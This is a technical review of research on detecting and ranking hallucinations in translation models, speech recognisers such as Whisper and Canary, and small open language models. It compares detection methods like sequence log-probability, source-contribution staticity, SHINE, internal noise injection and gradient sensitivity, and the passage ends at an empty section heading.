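A comparison of released models can refute a claim about general susceptibility more easily than it can confirm one. If two tests meant to measure the same property rank the same models in unrelated orders, at least one test measures something else, or the property depends too much on the inputs to have a single ranking. It takes a fair number of models to tell whether the orders are unrelated or only look that way by chance. With 17 independent models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and closely related models provide less evidence than independent ones.

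Agreement between tests is harder to interpret, because two tests can produce similar rankings just because both mostly measure accuracy, or because they share a biased judge or a benchmark that some of the models were trained on. Near-matched pairs such as the two DeepSeek models are therefore more informative than a long ranking of models with very different abilities. But most of the pairs here can be picked from a published table after the fact. A search through many models and test sets will turn up some striking pairs by luck, and the statistical tests for matched models have to allow for that.

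Comparing two models, even well-matched ones, doesn't reveal how large a real difference in their tendency to hallucinate the test would miss. Researchers could find out by adding a deliberately damaged copy of an open model to the comparison, because they would then know that at least one model should do worse than another.

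## Do induced failures predict natural ones?

Users don't normally put a stray word in front of a sentence or a burst of noise before a phone call, so a test that uses such alterations may find failures that nobody would meet in practice. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) raises this objection to most previous work on hallucination in translation. Because hallucinations are rare, earlier researchers made them more frequent by altering inputs, adding faults to training data or testing models on unfamiliar kinds of text. They then counted hallucinations with automatic rules that nobody had checked on ordinary translations.

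If induced and natural hallucinations share symptoms, researchers can learn to detect natural ones by studying induced ones, which are easy to produce. Ranking models requires more than shared symptoms, because two models can show the same symptoms at very different rates. The model that fails more often on altered inputs must also hallucinate more often in ordinary use.

### Natural hallucinations among 1.3 million translations

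Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer on two-thirds of a news-translation corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. After they removed noisy pairs, about 1.3 million translations remained. They applied ten detection methods, picked the translations that looked worst on each, and added a sample from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators then labeled the resulting 3,415 translations.

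The translators found 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with less serious errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were unrelated to the source, 90 kept a little of its content, and 86 were oscillations. In one case, the model translated a German complaint that bus and underground tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm, as a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station.

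| Detection method | What it looks for | Result on the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated targets | The same translation for several sources | 47 flagged, of which 10 hallucinations |
| Top n-gram count | A phrase repeated more often than in the source | 32 flagged, all oscillations; missed the other 54 |
| Attention to the end marker | Attention concentrated on the token that ends the source | Almost all flagged translations were correct |
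| TokHal-Model | Words that resemble artificial corruptions | Most flagged translations were correct |
| COMET-QE | Low estimated quality, without a reference | Found errors, but few hallucinations |
| chrF2 below 1% | Almost no characters shared with the reference | 2 flagged out of 1.3 million |
| Ignored source words | Many source words that receive little attention | Good |
| Disagreement under dropout | Translations that vary when parts of the network are off | Good |
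| Sequence log-probability | Low average probability of the output's tokens | Best of those that need no reference |

Raunak and colleagues had used the first two rules to estimate hallucinations in their models' translations, and Dankers and Raunak also relied on recurring translations. According to the human labels, 18 of the 47 recurring translations were correct. Counting recurrences probably works better for models trained on repeated wrong translations, which they tend to copy, but the counts are doubtful for ordinary models.

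The chrF2 result is weaker evidence against input-altering tests than it seems, because chrF2 compares sequences of characters, and two unrelated English sentences nearly always share some. The two-threshold test compares words. The hotel translation shares no pair of adjacent words with its reference, so its adjusted BLEU is zero and a word-based threshold would flag it.

The most successful method that needs no reference is also the simplest. For a translation $y$ of $L$ tokens from a source $x$, it is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the whole translation, divided by the number of tokens:

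$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{L}$$

The dropout results give some support to altering inputs, although the paper criticises that practice. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, so it alters the model rather than the input sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probability, used dropout to generate ten alternatives for each, and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to about a third. The researchers conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation. If a small change to the model often turns a natural hallucination into a good translation, small changes to the input could plausibly identify well-translated sentences that are at risk of hallucination. Fully detached hallucinations, the worst failures, were the hardest to repair, so the argument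 is weakest for them.

These results all come from one model and one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) collected human labels for 18 translation directions and found that conclusions about detectors drawn from a single language pair largely did not hold across those directions.

### Learning the signs from altered sentences

The best evidence that induced failures resemble natural ones comes from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They took 50,000 English sentences from the training data of an English-to-Chinese model and altered them by deleting characters, capitalising words or inserting a token at the start. They kept a case if the original translation was reasonable (BLEU above 0.3 against the reference), the new translation was very different from the original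 translation (BLEU below 0.03), and the model had not copied the English.

This produced 2,200 pairs, 1,307 of them by inserting tokens. In one pair, a few misspellings in a sentence about Republicans living abroad turned a good translation into a notice about administrators' right to delete comments. Each pair contains a good translation and a hallucinated one, made from nearly identical sentences, so the topic and difficulty of the text can't explain differences in how the model processed them.

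To look for such differences, Xu and colleagues used layerwise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from each token the model produces. At every layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions, and keeps the total constant. At the input, this divides the credit for output token $t$ between the source tokens $x_i$ and the tokens $y_j$ that the model had already written:

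$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

When a model hallucinated, the source's total share was slightly higher, by about 0.1, although one might expect it to fall. The model also used the source differently. In a good translation, the credit moves from word to word as the translation proceeds, but in a hallucination it stayed on a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, at almost every step.

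Xu and colleagues call this staticity. They split the output into segments of $k$ tokens, average the source contributions within each segment to get vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_m$, and average the cosine similarity of neighbouring vectors:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\cos(\mathbf{v}_j, \mathbf{v}_{j+1})$$

If the contributions of a source's three words shift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one segment to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the next, the similarity is 0.43. If they shift only to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it is 0.98. Among the altered sentences, average staticity was 2.2 standard deviations higher for fluent hallucinations than for the original translations, and 3.2 higher for repetitive ones.

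The researchers then trained a tiny neural network, with fewer than 400 parameters, to recognise hallucinations from these contributions. For each language pair, it learned from about 1,000 examples, all produced by altering sentences. They tested it on unaltered text, using TED talks for English to Chinese and European Union legislation for German to English. Bilingual annotators labelled 111 of 408 Chinese translations and 189 of 423 English ones as hallucinations.

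| Detector | AUROC, German to English | AUROC, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Source contributions without staticity | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| The same features from attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| XLM-R, trained on artificial mismatches | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| The translation model's own probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |

Signs learned from induced hallucinations therefore also helped detect hallucinations in unaltered sentences, and staticity accounted for most of the success. The researchers trained XLM-R, a much larger language model, on pairs they had mismatched or corrupted, and on German it did no better than guessing. Making a model produce its own failures may give more realistic examples than constructing fake ones. But the attention-based detector learned from the same altered sentences and did poorly, so the choice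 of measure matters too.

These test sentences were unaltered but not typical. Xu and colleagues chose unfamiliar kinds of text and mostly low-scoring translations to get enough hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues count unfamiliar text among the artificial settings they criticise. A smaller test on 10,000 ordinary news sentences comes closer to normal use. Of the 20 translations that the source-contribution detector scored as most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations. When the researchers required a second detector, based on sentence similarity, to flag the translation too, precision rose to 89%, which fits eight correct flags out of nine. Nobody labelled the thousands of translations that the detectors did not flag, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

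The model's own probability was the best reference-free method in one study, on German news, and worse than guessing in the other, on German legislation. Xu and colleagues found that it could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common words. Legal text has many unusual terms, which probably makes this worse. A symptom can therefore fail on a new kind of text even when the languages are the same.

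### Two measures of the source's influence

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) tested the source's total contribution on the labelled news translations, using a different measure, ALTI+. A low contribution identified hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.849, or 0.987 for those fully detached from the source. The source thus seems to influence natural hallucinations less, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it influenced induced ones slightly more.

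This may be a real difference between induced and natural failures, which would support the objection, or it may come from the measures. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied ALTI+ to induced hallucinations and found that the model largely ignored the source. But it induced them by inserting an unknown token into the partly written translation, not into the source sentence, which could itself weaken the source's influence. Applying both measures to both kinds of hallucination would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

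### Seven recognisers on real earnings calls

For speech, the main evidence on natural hallucinations is a dataset called HALAS. To build it, Barański and colleagues had people label seven speech recognisers' transcripts of company earnings calls. They started with 119 hours of calls by speakers from 27 countries, split into 57,390 clips. To find difficult clips, they calculated the word error rate (WER) between every pair of recognisers, treating one transcript as the reference for the other, and took those with the highest average. Two annotators labelled each clip, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87), and a third resolved disagreements. The dataset contains 3,611 clips.

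| Recogniser | Clips with a hallucination (%) | WER (%) | Share of hallucinations from its ten commonest phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4 | 41.1 | 48 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8 | 31.5 | 59 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4 | 37.3 | 66 |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4 | 110.5 | 34 |
| Canary-1B | 33.6 | 48.5 | 44 |
| Parakeet | 33.7 | 42.9 | 83 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8 | 74.2 | 53 |

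The rank correlation between hallucination rate and WER is 0.64, but with only seven models, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance. Parakeet and Canary-1B hallucinate at almost the same rate, but the severity differs. When Barański and colleagues had a language model grade the hallucinations, it rated most of Parakeet's as minor insertions and more than 38% of Canary-1B's as seriously changing or contradicting the meaning.

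Because the researchers chose clips on which recognisers disagreed, these rates do not estimate how often the recognisers hallucinate in everyday use. The choice could also affect how the recognisers rank. Seven recognisers form 21 pairs, and if only one invents a long passage, disagreement rises in the six pairs that include it. The selection therefore favours clips on which a single recogniser went badly wrong, which could exaggerate the hallucination rate of a model with unusual failures.

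Most text measures identified the labelled hallucinations with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but perplexity and the ratio of transcript lengths reached at most 0.62. Jasiński and colleagues found that all three of their detectors for Whisper large-v3 missed 12% of hallucinations, nearly all single words such as "was". The WER was as low as 6.25% with some hallucinations, so natural hallucinations in speech can be much smaller than the complete breakdowns that the three-threshold rule counts.

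### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

In their earlier study of non-speech audio, Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of noises, silence and everyday sounds. It produced words for 121,378 of them (40.3%). "Thank you" made up 25% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. The rate depended strongly on duration. When the researchers cut or joined 200 recordings to fixed lengths, Whisper hallucinated on 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty.

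They also added non-speech sounds before or after 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, without covering any of the speech. The correct transcript stays the same, so this is a clean version of the noise test for recognisers with planted faults. The rate of detected hallucinations rose from 0.3% with one second of added sound to 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty. These figures count only loops and phrases from a list of known hallucinations, so they miss any other invented text. Part of the increase may come from Whisper processing audio in 30-second segments and using extra rules for longer recordings.

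Long stretches without speech occur in real recordings, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations for speakers with longer pauses. This alteration is therefore harder to dismiss as artificial than a random extra word.

The invented phrases overlap too. Of the eight most common outputs on non-speech audio, all seven recognisers in HALAS also invented "thank you", "you", "the" and "okay" on real speech, and six invented "so". The phrases that most of the recognisers invented on real speech also include "question" and "ahead", which suit an earnings call, but not "thanks for watching", which probably comes from video subtitles.

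Jasiński and colleagues tested whether a list of phrases transcribed from non-speech audio could identify Whisper's hallucinations on real speech. Flagging transcripts that contained a listed phrase missing from the correct transcript gave an AUROC of 0.776. Much of that score probably comes from the correct transcript rather than the list, since the rate of inserted words alone reached 0.812. Without the correct transcript, the list scored 0.538, barely better than guessing, because people on calls also say listed phrases such as "thank you" and "okay".

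Whisper's activations provide better evidence of a shared mechanism. Barański and colleagues trained a detector on its activations for the HALAS clips and tested it on speech with added non-speech sounds, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues did for translation. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of hallucinations caught, rose from 56% on HALAS to 77%. Most of that improvement is misleading, because F1 tends to rise with the proportion of outputs that are hallucinations. The published figures imply that this proportion was about 46% in the second set, compared with 15% in the HALAS test clips. The detector caught more hallucinations in the second set (73%, compared with 59%), but it also wrongly flagged more good outputs (about 14%, compared with 9%). It therefore worked about equally well on both sets, which is good evidence that natural and induced hallucinations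 look similar inside Whisper.

### The same symptoms, a different order

None of these detection results can be used to rank models, because a detector's AUROC can be as high for a model that hallucinates once in 10,000 sentences as for one that hallucinates once in ten. For translation, the only comparison of four models on both altered and unaltered sentences gave a rank correlation of zero. For speech, one can compare the human-labelled rates in HALAS with separate tests on non-speech audio.

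*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports how often three versions of Whisper produced words for recordings without speech:

| Recordings | Whisper large-v2 (%) | Whisper large-v3 (%) | Whisper turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real earnings calls (HALAS) | 43.8 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Silence with background noise | 85.7 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Music | 98.7 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Other non-speech sounds | 98.8 | 89.9 | 80.7 |

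Large-v2 did worst on every set, but with three models, two unrelated rankings would agree on the worst one a third of the time. The order of large-v3 and turbo varies between sets. They differ by only one or two recordings on silence and on music, but large-v3 did clearly worse than turbo on other non-speech sounds and hallucinated less than turbo on real speech. The tests also used different settings for generating text, which could account for some of the change in order.

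Canary-1B and Whisper large-v3 are a more interesting comparison because their ordinary error rates are close. *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) reports WERs of 12.1% for Canary and 11.3% for Whisper on a standard test set from the same earnings calls. On 48 hours of music and noise, Canary invented 71 characters per minute and Whisper 115. But on the HALAS clips Canary hallucinated more often, in 33.6% of clips against Whisper's 23.8%. The first test measures characters per minute and the second measures the share of clips affected, and the choice of HALAS clips may also have put Canary at a disadvantage.

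Canary's training is another possible explanation. Puvvada and colleagues trained it on 300 hours of non-speech audio to reduce such output, and without that training it invented 96 characters per minute. Training on recordings without speech may do little to prevent inventions in the middle of real speech, just as training on altered sentences protected translation models mainly against the alterations they had seen.

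Even tests that all use non-speech audio can rank models differently. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* compared three sizes of Whisper on three collections of sounds. On city noises, large-v3 produced text for 76.1% of clips and the medium version for 14.5%. On a broader collection, large-v3's rate was 21.35% and the medium version's was 42.0%. The paper reports the same 21.35% for the small version on that collection, which could be a copying error. If the large-v3 figure is wrong, the ranking may not have reversed.

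A model can also have a low hallucination rate on non-speech audio because it is generally less likely to output text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested a version of Whisper turbo that the company Mesolitica had retrained on Malay speech and non-speech audio. It produced words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But when a clip contained a spoken word or phrase repeated several times, it produced no text in 58% of cases. It also correctly transcribed only 41% of short spoken phrases in 83 languages, compared with 68% for turbo, although some of that drop probably comes from its specialisation in Malay. A tester who used only non-speech recordings would rank this model best by a wide margin and would not notice that it also omits real speech.

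## Language models: what an unstable answer reveals

A tester who has a language model's weights can add noise to the numbers that represent a word, or to the model's internal activations while it writes, as well as reword the question. Researchers have mostly used such changes to judge single answers, but they disagree about whether a changed or an unchanged answer is a sign of hallucination.

The hallucination studies below used small open models, mostly versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

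### Noise on the names in a question

Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, developed a method called SHINE, which adds noise to the names in a prompt. If an answer depends on what the model has learned about a name, scrambling the name should change it. An invented answer depends much less on the name in the first place. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the names and noun phrases in the prompt with a standard language-processing program.
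2. Decide how much noise to give each phrase. A phrase gets more noise if it received more of the model's attention during the answer, and less if the model considers the phrase improbable.
3. Add random noise to the phrase's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) wherever it occurs in the prompt or the answer.
4. Run the model over the same answer again. At each position, compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens with the original ones.
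5. Average the larger half of these differences, and repeat the process with ten sets of random noise. If the result is below a threshold, classify the answer as fabricated.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For every possible token, it takes the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one, multiplies this by the original probability, and adds up the results:

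$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{\hat P(t)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If noise makes them equally likely, the KL divergence is 0.37. If it only shifts them to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002.

In a pilot with Llama-2-13B and 12 answers of each kind, the average divergence was 0.92 for correct answers and 0.21 for answers about things that don't exist. It was highest (1.36) for answers that contradicted facts the model had learned. SHINE therefore needs a second test for contradictions, which checks whether noise makes the answer's tokens more probable. An increase suggests that the answer contradicts what the model learned. SHINE passes unclear cases to SelfCheckGPT, an existing method that compares an answer with other answers to the same question.

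Because SHINE combines two scores, Lee and colleagues report accuracies for the whole method instead of an AUROC. On questions about real and invented things, its accuracy with Llama-2-13B was 83.7%, compared with 76.7% for the best competing method. For the noise test alone, the share of fabricated answers below the best threshold exceeded the share of other answers below it by 82 percentage points, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.82 on those answers.

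SHINE may perform less well in practice. Step 2 weakens the noise for improbable names, so a made-up animal such as "Hornoda" tends to get a low score partly because of this design. This isn't the whole explanation, since the pilot gave every name the same noise and still found a gap. The researchers also had the models write the contradictory answers on request, and one of these describes an Indian film director as an alien from the planet Zorgon. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions for which the models produced some of the wrong answers unprompted, SHINE was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate than SelfCheckGPT alone.

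SHINE needs access to embeddings, attention weights and the probabilities of all tokens. It also needs some labelled answers to set its thresholds.

### A disturbance written for each answer

Another approach starts by asking the model whether its own answer is true. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, then add a sentence after the answer and ask again. The model writes this sentence specifically for that question and answer, with instructions to change the tone but not contradict the content. They call the method Sample-Specific Prompting. In its simplest form, the score is the change in the probability that the model calls its answer true. With $Q$ for the question, $A$ for the answer, $N$ for the added sentence and $T$ for the request to judge the answer,

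$$\Delta P = \left|P(\text{True} \mid Q, A, T) - P(\text{True} \mid Q, A, N, T)\right|$$

Luo and colleagues expect a larger change for true answers, because the model's confidence starts high and can fall further. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, would suggest that the answer is true. A change after a meaning-preserving perturbation is usually interpreted the opposite way.

The full method measures the model's internal state instead of its stated confidence. A small trained network converts activations from the middle of the model into vectors $z$ (without the sentence) and $\tilde z$ (with it), and the score is one minus their cosine similarity:

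$$1 - \cos(z, \tilde z)$$

A second small network adjusts the added sentence's embeddings to make the difference more informative. Both networks learn from only 100 labelled answers. The average AUROC over four sets of questions was 0.754 for Llama-3-8B and 0.727 for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier that used undisturbed activations reached 0.717 and 0.680, so the disturbance and the extra training together added about 0.04 to 0.05.

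The training objective rewards the networks for making $z$ and $\tilde z$ dissimilar when the answer is true (a similarity below 0.3) and similar when it is hallucinated (above 0.7), so the result doesn't show that true answers are naturally less stable. When the researchers removed the network that produces the vectors, the average AUROC for Llama-3-8B fell to 0.658, and on one set of questions it was only 0.579.

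The simple version needs only the probability of the word "True", which some commercial services provide. The full version needs embeddings and activations.

### Noise inside the model

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, alter the model rather than the question. They add random numbers between zero and a chosen maximum to the activations in roughly the top third of the model's layers. They draw new numbers for each answer and keep them fixed throughout it, so each answer comes from a slightly different model. They also keep the usual randomness in word choice.

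After ten answers, they count how often each final answer occurs and compute the entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of answers that give result $j$,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The entropy of the answers is zero when they all agree and rises as they spread out. For example, if a model gives three answers to an arithmetic problem, and two are 3 and one is 4, the entropy is 0.64. High entropy counts as a sign of hallucination.

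Noise is added because ordinary sampling reflects only the word probabilities of one trained model. The same training data could have produced a somewhat different model, and an answer that depends on which one training happened to produce is less trustworthy. On arithmetic problems with Llama-2-7B, entropies from noise alone and from ordinary sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58, so the two measures carry partly different information.

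| Model | GSM8K arithmetic, no noise | GSM8K arithmetic, with noise | TriviaQA, no noise | TriviaQA, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.776 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.751 |

The AUROCs in the table show a consistent but modest benefit, larger for arithmetic than for trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a calculation. The method needs no training, but it does need access to activations and labelled answers for choosing the noise strength, which the researchers set separately for each model and question set.

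### Removing words from the question

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alters inputs by removing phrases. Their example is a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the All-Stars. Clapton played with the All-Stars, so Stewart is right, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" is more strongly associated with Clapton in the training data, and that this outweighed the other clue.

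Their detector works in two stages. It first measures how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer $y_c$ to an alternative $y_a$. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer to prompt $x$, this margin is

$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x)$$

It then replaces the embeddings of one phrase at a time with an average embedding and records how much the margin changes. In the second stage, it removes an influential phrase from the prompt and repeats the measurements on the remaining phrases. A trained classifier uses the results of both stages to predict whether the original answer was correct.

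The first stage isn't enough by itself, because correct answers also depend on particular words. On questions about scientists, blanking out a keyword changed the preference by an average of 0.453 when the model was wrong and 0.500 when it was right. The difference should appear afterwards, since removing a misleading phrase can lead the model to prefer the correct answer, while removing a useful clue tends to leave it undecided.

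With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.949 on TriviaQA and 0.919 on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On the questions about scientists it was 0.794, or 0.910 when the researchers kept only questions where they had confirmed the model knew the relevant facts. A detector trained on the scientist questions also worked on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings (0.931). But on GSM8K arithmetic, the AUROC was only 0.74 to 0.76 across three models.

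Tong and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic result is weaker because calculations have many steps, so a mistake need not come from any single phrase. Their own classification of errors doesn't fit this explanation well. They attribute 47% of the arithmetic errors to a distracting association, the kind of error the method is supposed to catch, but only 11% of the TriviaQA errors, even though TriviaQA gave the highest AUROC. They warn that the percentages aren't strictly comparable between question sets, but the strong TriviaQA result probably depends on something other than distraction.

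The method needs a plausible alternative answer, the probabilities of both answers, embeddings, and labelled answers for the classifier. For DROP and GSM8K, Tong and colleagues had a language model write the alternative answers.

### Is a hallucination more sensitive or less?

A fifth method seems to contradict SHINE. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, add noise to the embeddings of the whole question and find that *high* sensitivity indicates a hallucination. They measure the gradient, which describes how changing each of the model's weights would affect the probability of its answer. They use only the weights in the model's last block, and only the part of the answer that names a person, place or other entity. With $g$ for the gradient before the noise and $\tilde g$ for the gradient after it, the score is

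$$S = \|g\| \times \left(1 - \cos(g, \tilde g)\right)$$

The score is the length of the original gradient multiplied by a measure of how far noise turns it. A gradient of length 3 that turns by 60 degrees scores 1.5, while one of length 0.5 that turns by 10 degrees scores about 0.008.

| Study | What it disturbs | What it measures | Sign of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Names in the prompt and answer | Probabilities of next tokens | Little change, for fabrications |
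| Luo and colleagues | Text after the answer | Confidence or internal state | Little change |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations during the answer | Agreement among ten answers | Disagreement |
| Tong and colleagues | Phrases in the question | Preference between two answers | A learned pattern over two stages |
| Liew and colleagues | The whole question | Gradient with respect to the weights | Large change |

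The studies conflict mostly because they measure different things. Liew and colleagues study "stubborn hallucinations", which they define as wrong answers whose probabilities hardly change under small disturbances. Such answers would therefore also have low sensitivity by SHINE's measure. The gradient changes instead, but SHINE doesn't measure it.

Liew and colleagues assume that the probabilities of correct answers are stable under noise, but correct answers in the SHINE pilot changed a lot. A likely reason for the difference is that SHINE concentrates its noise on the name, which can make the name unrecognisable and so remove the evidence. The gradient method is meant to explore only small changes that leave the question meaningful. This explanation is unconfirmed, partly because the papers state noise strength in different units. Lee and colleagues use multiples of the usual spread of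 embedding values, and Liew and colleagues use absolute numbers.

The two papers also studied different errors. SHINE's fabrications were answers about nonexistent things, whereas the gradient study used ordinary questions with real answers. SHINE's answers that contradicted the model's knowledge were *more* sensitive to noise than correct answers. So neither paper supports a general rule that hallucinations are sensitive or insensitive to noise.

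### Errors the model repeats

When asked which world number one in tennis is the daughter of Melanie Molitor, Llama-2-13B answered "Serena Williams" ten times out of ten. The correct answer is Martina Hingis. As in the medical-image study, asking repeatedly can't expose an error like this. SelfCheckGPT caught only 17.6% of this model's fabricated answers about nonexistent things, while SHINE caught 91.2%. SHINE also caught the tennis error, with a score of 0.04 against a threshold of about 1.

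To study repeated errors, Liew and colleagues generated five answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers largely agreed in meaning. They then tested how well the gradient score separated consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 across two Llama models and three sets of questions. On SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia articles, its AUROC was about 0.12 higher than that of the next-best method for both models. On the other two sets, the lead was only 0.005 to 0.027.

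Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 on the selected answers, and in two of the six comparisons it did better than on the full set of questions. If the selected answers had contained no disagreement, it should have done no better than guessing. Some disagreement must therefore have remained, so the test did not fully exclude it.

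Liew and colleagues suggest that the gradient helps because a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so its answer doesn't depend on exact weights, while a memorised error works only with a narrow range of weights. They measured this dependence directly for some answers. It was about 2.5 times as strong for repeated errors as for facts, and its correlation with their score was 0.855.

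Their mathematical argument gives weaker support. It assumes that the gradient is zero before noise is added. But the length of that gradient is one of the factors multiplied to get the score, so the score would be zero for every answer. In practice the gradient isn't zero, and its length depends partly on how confident the model is. The score therefore mixes the effect of the noise with ordinary confidence. Testing each factor separately would show how much the noise contributes.

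Noise strength also matters more than Liew and colleagues suggest. With Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 as the noise varied, although they describe the variation as less than 2%.

Rare facts are the most serious problem for a test of whole models. A model may have to memorise these too, so the gradient score can flag a correct answer about an obscure subject. Liew and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable in high-stakes uses, but when models are compared, the false alarms could count against the model that knows more obscure facts. The method also requires access to gradients, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface.

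### When the question is unclear

An answer may be unstable because the question is ambiguous. "When did the team win the championship?" could refer to any of several teams, and a model that gives different years could be right about a different team each time. If the answer key contains only one of those years, a tester would count the others as hallucinations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tried to identify ambiguous questions by making small changes to their wording. They replaced words with synonyms, expanded "who's" to "who is", changed "when" to "at what time", or added a short opening phrase. They made these changes using fixed rules, so no model had to interpret the question. They pooled the answers to all the versions and measured how much the answers disagreed.

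A language model asked to paraphrase an ambiguous question may settle on one meaning, removing some of the ambiguity the paraphrases are supposed to reveal. This happened on AQuA, a set of questions about photographs. Model-written paraphrases lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.708 to 0.637, and for ambiguous questions they made the answers agree more than repeating the original question did.

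Giving a model strict rules reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. When a language model made the same edits as the fixed program, the AUROC was slightly lower on all four sets of questions, by 0.013 to 0.040.

A hallucination test that uses model-written paraphrases can make answers to ambiguous questions look more reliable than they are, because the paraphrasing model may settle on one meaning. If one tested model would naturally interpret the question the same way and another wouldn't, the first has an advantage unrelated to hallucination.

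Ambiguity is also hard to screen out automatically. With Gemma-3-27B on AQuA, the rule-based detector found 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly all the ambiguous questions it missed involved an unclear reference, such as one that could apply to several objects in the photograph. The model often kept choosing the most obvious object. Of the 46 false alarms, 22 were counting questions, where the model was probably just bad at counting. A tester can't tell from the answers alone whether the question or the model is responsible, so people still need to check the questions.

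### What the question gives away

Some detectors may succeed by recognising difficult questions, without measuring anything about the model's knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways this can happen:

- An answer key may be incomplete. If it lists Daniel Bernoulli's field only as physics, "mathematics" counts as a hallucination, and a detector can learn which kinds of question have such gaps.
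- A model may be better at some subjects than others. A detector can then flag every history question, including those the model answers correctly.
- Some formats are easier to guess. A yes/no question has at least a 50% chance of a correct answer, so a detector can learn to trust the answers to all yes/no questions.

They propose to estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), and subtract it. If $\mathcal A$ is a measure of performance such as AUROC, $s_Q$ is information about the question and $s_M$ is information about the model, then

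$$\mathcal A(s_M) \approx \mathcal A(s_Q, s_M) - \mathcal A(s_Q)$$

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 and a version that uses only information about the question reaches 0.72. Information about the model then adds only 0.08. This subtraction can understate the contribution of information about the model when the two kinds of information overlap. A question may look obscure and also concern something the model doesn't know, and the subtraction counts all of that overlap as information about the question.

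Seo and colleagues studied detectors that predict an error before the model answers, but their criticism also applies to some of the disturbance methods. SHINE's main test set labels an answer as fabricated because the question concerns something that doesn't exist. That label depends on the question, so it would be the same for any model that answered. Someone who knew every real animal could recognise "Hornoda" as invented without looking at the model.

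The classifier of Tong and colleagues learns from labelled answers, so it could pick up such patterns, but its success on new subjects makes it unlikely that it relies simply on the subject. Liu and colleagues don't train a classifier, so their method can't learn to associate history questions with hallucination. But answer entropy may still depend on the question format, since answers can vary less when there are only a few options.

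### What the benchmark gives away

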